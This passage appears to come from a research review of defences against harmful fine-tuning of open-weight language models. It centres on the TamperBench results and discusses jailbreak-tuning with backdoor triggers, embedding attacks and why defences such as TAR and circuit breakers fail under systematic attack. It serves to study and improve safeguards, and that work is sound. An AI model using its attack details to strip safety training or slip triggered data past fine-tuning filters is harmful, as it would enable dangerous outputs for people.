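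Tuning on several benchmarks appears to have mattered, because the results did not generalise when the agents tuned their methods on only one. This fits *DARWIN*, where training on more varied attacks gave better protection against new families of attacks. It is less consistent with *AttentionSwitch*, where plain requests were enough, but that method changes the model in a much more restricted way.

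The improvement came with a drop in instruction-following that the automatic checks were too coarse to catch. The researchers rejected methods that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for prompt attacks. None of the three tests measures over-refusal, so a method could also pass while making the model refuse more harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

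## Whether resistance carries over between attacks on training data and weights

Teams that harden models often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. A 2025 review of open problems with open-weight models, by Casper and colleagues, found that even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers ran the attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as a reason to test all models and defences in the same way.

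Hossain and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Qi, Wei and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, as evidence that unreliable tests had already led to conclusions that others contested or overturned. *Deep Ignorance* cites the same paper and a 2025 study by Che and colleagues for the finding that TAR, a method that simulates whole attacks during training, struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its own comparison partly for this reason.

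### Nine kinds of tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations. The benchmark, which grew out of the SafeTuneBed toolkit, includes nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, one by updating all the weights and the other by training only a low-rank adapter. These imitate a user who weakens the model's refusals by accident. Another two use the same methods with harmful completions, and a fifth uses harmful completions in another language.

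Three other attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a disguise to the prompts in the harmful examples so that the model learns to comply when a prompt contains it. The disguise can be a backdoor trigger, an appeal to goals that compete with safety, or a change of style. The ninth attack searches for input vectors that make the model comply, without changing its weights.

The researchers tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they used an automated search to try 40 combinations of training settings. The embedding attack took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so they ran it with one fixed configuration. In total, they ran 321 attacks per model, or about 6,700 across all models.

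A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing its answer was. A model that answered every request vaguely could score lower than one that answered most of them in detail, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that the model answered 74% of the requests.

The search counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. A model that started at 40% could fall no lower than 36%. Without this limit, the search sometimes chose attacks that had badly damaged the model. Qwen3-8B, for example, lost about 41 percentage points of accuracy in the run of one attack that looked most harmful.

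The limit on the drop in MMLU-Pro accuracy is a reasonable but imprecise way to exclude broken models. The researchers used 560 questions, so an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about two points, half the permitted drop. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on a biology research test did not follow this pattern, so a model could stay within the limit and still lose much of its skill in biology.

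### Every model failed at least one attack

The worst-case score, the highest from any of the nine attacks, exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Jailbreak-tuning was typically the most severe attack. (The 0.74 figure does not cover the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models that the researchers tested separately, with 30 trials per attack instead of 40.)

Larger models were not clearly safer within this range, and safety training had opposite effects in two families. The table gives the average harmfulness score after the malicious attacks, according to a second judge that the researchers used to check their results:

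| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Harmfulness scores don't show that Llama's instruction training makes its refusals easier to remove, because a model that can't follow a request scores low even if it doesn't refuse. In an earlier version of the paper, Hossain and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama models refused about as often after an attack as the base models did, but wrote better answers. They also sorted by hand ten answers that the smallest Llama base model gave before any attack, and nine continued the prompt instead of replying to it.

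The worst-case score is also a poor measure of how much damage the attack did. In the earlier version, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.65 before any tampering and 0.89 after the worst attack, so most of the harm was present before the attack.

A more determined attacker could probably push these scores higher. The earlier version of the benchmark used less harmful data, and its lowest worst-case score was about 0.68. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger harmful dataset raised the best score for one attack from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

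### Does hardening against one kind of fine-tuning protect against another?

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights released by the defences' developers. Of these, only TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training, so it gives the most direct evidence on whether training against some fine-tuning attacks helps against others.

On average it helped a good deal. The second judge gave the undefended model an average of 0.76 after the malicious attacks and TAR an average of 0.41, a reduction of 46%. In the worst case, however, TAR still scored above 0.74. Since the undefended model cannot have scored more than 1, TAR reduced the worst-case score by less than

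$$\frac{1 - 0.74}{1} = 26\%$$

The same limit applies to the other four defended models. (The earlier version put TAR's worst case 0.21 below the undefended model's 0.88. It also stated that every model above 1 billion parameters exceeded 0.77, and both cannot be true.)

A low average can hide one attack that works. Suppose a defended model's harmfulness score is 0.35 under six attacks and 0.76 under a seventh. Its average is 0.41, but anyone who tries all seven gets a model about as harmful as an undefended one. The average does partly reflect how much searching an attacker may have to do, but that may not be much of an obstacle for someone who has the weights and a couple of days to spare.

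TAR's average is probably lower partly because the model lost ability. Before any attack, the released model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other defended models scored at least 40%. The prompt required the letter of an option, which the model failed to give in 22% of its answers, but more lenient grading by a language model raised its score only to 24%. A model this weak may write less convincing answers to dangerous requests even when it complies.

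The accuracy limit also favors TAR over the others. A 10% drop from 18% is 1.8 points, barely more than the standard error of 1.6 points, so the search could have discarded some successful attacks on TAR because of chance errors in a few knowledge questions.

To check their software, the researchers also hardened a model with code copied from the original TAR project and ran five attacks from the TAR paper. The defence lowered the average score from 0.760 to 0.717, a small improvement that agrees with the modest effect on refusals that Tamirisa and colleagues reported.

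RepNoise failed to protect against new harmful data, which is an easier test than a new kind of fine-tuning. TAR resisted a two-stage attack only after its developers added that attack to the training, as we would expect if the defence builds resistance to particular attacks more than general resistance to harmful training.

### Why independent results are worse

Suppose a defence fails under one in twenty of the training settings an attacker might choose. A team that tests three settings picked at random has an 86% chance of seeing no failure, while an attacker who tries 40 has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. The two could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

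*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* shows how much a single setting can matter. The researchers took versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from which various methods had removed hazardous biology, then trained them on the subject again. They repeated this with five sizes of update. The accuracy figures come from a four-option test on which guessing scores 25%:

| Defence | Accuracy before retraining | With the smallest updates | Fastest recovery |
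|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | above 60% after about 66 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | above 60% after about 30 steps |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1% | 59.5% after about 300 steps | above 60% after about 23 steps |

TAR seems to withstand more than 500 steps of attack when the updates are smallest, about as many as its developers claimed, but it loses most of its effect in 66 steps when the updates are larger. A report that a defence "resists 500 steps" therefore means little unless it covers a wide range of settings. The number of steps is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort, since an attacker who can choose the settings would rarely choose the slowest.

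Results are also hard to compare because studies measure harm differently. The Vaccine paper used the BeaverTails questions, while the latent adversarial training paper used StrongREJECT and a GPT-4 judge. Hossain and colleagues compared how several measures changed across 48 combinations of model and attack. The rank correlation between StrongREJECT and three other harm measures was between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 would mean they ranked the changes in the same order. Two teams could therefore rank the same attacks or defences differently because they used different measures.

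A judge that only checks for refusals also counts nonsense as harm. When the researchers read ten answers from an untampered Qwen3-4B, five were refusals and five were incoherent, so such a judge would have given an attack success rate of 50% before any attack. StrongREJECT reduces this problem by also scoring how specific and convincing an answer is, and the limit on lost accuracy reduces it further.

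A defence can also look better because the attacked model becomes incoherent, as happened in Rosati and colleagues' small demonstration of immunisation. The accuracy limit helps defences designed to damage a model during harmful training, because an attack that destroys the model's general ability no longer counts. This is fair if the attacker needs a capable model, but measuring only at the end of training can miss a dangerous copy saved halfway through. *TamperTest*, another benchmark, therefore measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results in a "tamper resistance integral". Existing defences also showed weaknesses in its tests.

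Defences may also fail because another team applies them to a model or dataset they were not tuned for. The TamperBench toolkit includes its own versions of seven hardening methods, and Hossain and colleagues checked most of them in settings close to those of the original papers. These are results from four of the checks:

| Defence | Check | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Harmfulness after fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B | 0.18 | 0.03 |
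| CTRL | Harmfulness after fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| TAR | Average harmfulness after five attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.760 | 0.717 |
| CRL | Success of a GCG prompt attack, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% | 5% |

CTRL rewrites training data so that the model finds it more predictable, and CRL trains the model to represent harmful prompts similarly to one another, so that it can't give detailed answers to them. All four methods helped in these checks. But the attack on Booster raised the undefended model's score only to 0.18, so Booster's resistance to it is no evidence that Booster would resist a search over many strong attacks.

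The other three checks had mixed results. With Targeted Vaccine, 7% of answers were harmful after fine-tuning, compared with 15% in its original paper. SDD is designed so that training on harmful data damages the model. It protected against training on ten examples, and the model lost general ability after training on 50 or 100, roughly as intended, but SDD needed larger updates than its developers had used. RSN-Tune, which retrains selected neurons to preserve refusals during benign fine-tuning, showed no benefit, and neither did its developers' own code.

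Targeted Vaccine passed its original test but was unusable on the Llama-3 8B models, where it cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 40% to about 8%. The hardened models often copied an example from the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. The original test measured ability after fine-tuning on a specific task, so it would not have revealed this problem. CTRL caused a similar collapse, but so did ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The cause was therefore probably the data or training settings, and better tuning might fix it.

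The main conclusion of *TamperBench* is that current hardening methods largely fail under systematic attack. The evidence supports this well for the released models. For the toolkit's own versions, it is harder to tell whether the idea is weak or the settings were poorly chosen. This is a reason to let the defender search for good settings as well, which the toolkit can do.

### Do defences against prompt attacks also resist fine-tuning?

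Four of the five defended models used methods that train against disturbances in the activations or change how the model represents harmful requests. These methods were latent adversarial training, circuit breakers (which the benchmark calls representation routing), CRL, and ReFAT, which simulates removing the model's internal signal for refusing. All four models had worst-case scores above 0.74, so at least one kind of tampering defeated each of them, whatever protection they had against prompts.

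In the earlier version of the benchmark, CRL seemed to give substantial protection on average. Its average score after malicious attacks was 0.52, compared with 0.77 for the undefended model. But its worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88, so it gave little protection against an attacker who could choose the best method. In the final version, CRL's average rose to 0.70, compared with 0.76 without the defence. Stronger attacks probably account for most of the change, although the two CRL averages also come from different judges.

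The results for circuit breakers are similar. *Deep Ignorance* reports that they were the most tamper-resistant defence in the benchmark by Che and colleagues, which suggests that some protection carries over from activations to weights. Yet in the retraining experiment above, a model with circuit breakers recovered hazardous biology knowledge in about 23 steps. Both results can hold if all the defences in the benchmark were weak.

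This pattern makes sense given how latent adversarial training works. It teaches the later layers to refuse even when the activations look somewhat unusual. Those layers can stay robust only while their weights stay the same, and harmful fine-tuning changes those weights. Fine-tuning also continues until the model complies, whereas latent adversarial training limits the size of the disturbances it adds to the activations.

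Prompt attacks and fine-tuning may both exploit shallow safety training, which mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, some protection might carry over between them. The benchmark does not rule out this shared weakness, because a defence could make refusals depend on more of the answer and still lose them to a longer attack. But if the weakness exists, fixing it was not enough to protect these four models.

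Resistance to fine-tuning does not always carry over to attacks through the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning but could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers helped with this, so the two defences complemented each other when an attacker used only one of these approaches. However, none of the defences tested, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

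*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance. Someone running an open model on their own computer may not need to train it, since changing the prompt or the activations takes much less effort. A model that resists every fine-tuning attack but complies with harmful requests after a small change to its activations would be little safer in that person's hands.

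### A fine-tuning service faces a weaker attacker

The benchmark assumes an attacker who has the weights and can do anything with them. Developers of defences for fine-tuning services can fairly object that a customer has far less power, because customers control little beyond the examples they upload and the provider can limit which settings they choose. Forty trials would require forty fine-tuning jobs on the provider's machines, which would cost money and could attract attention.

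The provider can also add other defences during and after training, and withdraw the model if an attack succeeds. A company that publishes weights can do neither once people have copied them. Average protection and weak resistance are therefore more useful to a provider, because an attacker with only a few attempts may never find the one method that works. A company that publishes weights learns more from how a defence performs in the worst case than from its average performance.

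The reply has limits, though. The benchmark's final version ran jailbreak-tuning with only harmful examples, which a competent filter should detect. The earlier version mixed them into a file that was 98% benign, and jailbreak-tuning was still typically the most severe attack. That experiment included no filter and let the attacker choose the training settings, so it overstates what a customer could do. But it shows that a small share of harmful data can be enough for a severe attack when the examples include a consistent disguise.

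Honest customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In the earlier version, fine-tuning on harmless text left the undefended Qwen3-8B with an average harmfulness score of 0.34, and versions of Llama-3-8B with scores from 0.41 to 0.62. The researchers had searched for the settings that did the most damage, which an honest customer would not do. Still, a provider that lets customers choose their own settings can't assume that fine-tuning on harmless text will leave the refusals intact.

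### Little evidence for defences applied during fine-tuning

TamperBench concentrates on defences built into a model before release, because nobody can force a user who has the model's weights to fine-tune them safely. It therefore leaves out methods such as BDS and Antibody, which give harmful-looking examples less weight during fine-tuning. Tests of BDS and Antibody varied the fine-tuning task, the base model and the share of harmful data, but in the main experiments the harmful examples were always plain answers to dangerous requests. These results show that the methods work against different amounts of this attack, but don't show that the resistance transfers to a different one.

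Jailbreak-tuning would be a good held-out attack for both methods, since each depends on a conflict between harmful answers and refusals. BDS trains on trusted refusals alongside the customer's file. If the harmful examples contain a trigger and the trusted refusals do not, the model can learn to comply only when the trigger is present. This happened in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, even with as many refusals as poisoned examples. The loss on the harmful examples could then fall, in which case BDS would stop reducing their weight.

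In the earlier example of Antibody's scoring, a harmful answer scored −35 against a generic refusal, which would give it almost no weight. If a disguise raised the answer's log-probability from −40 to −30 and lowered the refusal's from −5 to −25, the score would rise to −5, and the example could get a noticeable weight in a batch where benign examples also score poorly. These numbers are invented. The method's extra refusal training might prevent such a shift, but the published experiments don't show whether it does.

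A penalty on changes in the model's predictions may transfer better to unfamiliar triggers, because it uses the original model's answer to each prompt in the training file, including the prompts with the trigger. If the trigger has no effect on the original model, that model should still refuse, and the penalty then acts like an extra refusal example that contains the trigger. The penalty would help much less against a disguise that already gets the original model to comply, since it would preserve that compliance.

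There is some evidence that resistance from inoculation prompting carries over. In one experiment, it blocked a backdoor whose trigger the instruction did not name, though the trigger was conspicuous. Noise-robust losses have even less support, because their original tests mostly used wrong labels that were not designed to defeat them.

A useful experiment would tune each of these defences on all but one kind of harmful data, test it on the kind left out, and repeat this for every kind. It should report the worst result, the average, and how much accuracy honest customers lose. The attacker should control only the uploaded file, as a real customer does, but know which defence the provider uses and have several attempts to get past it.
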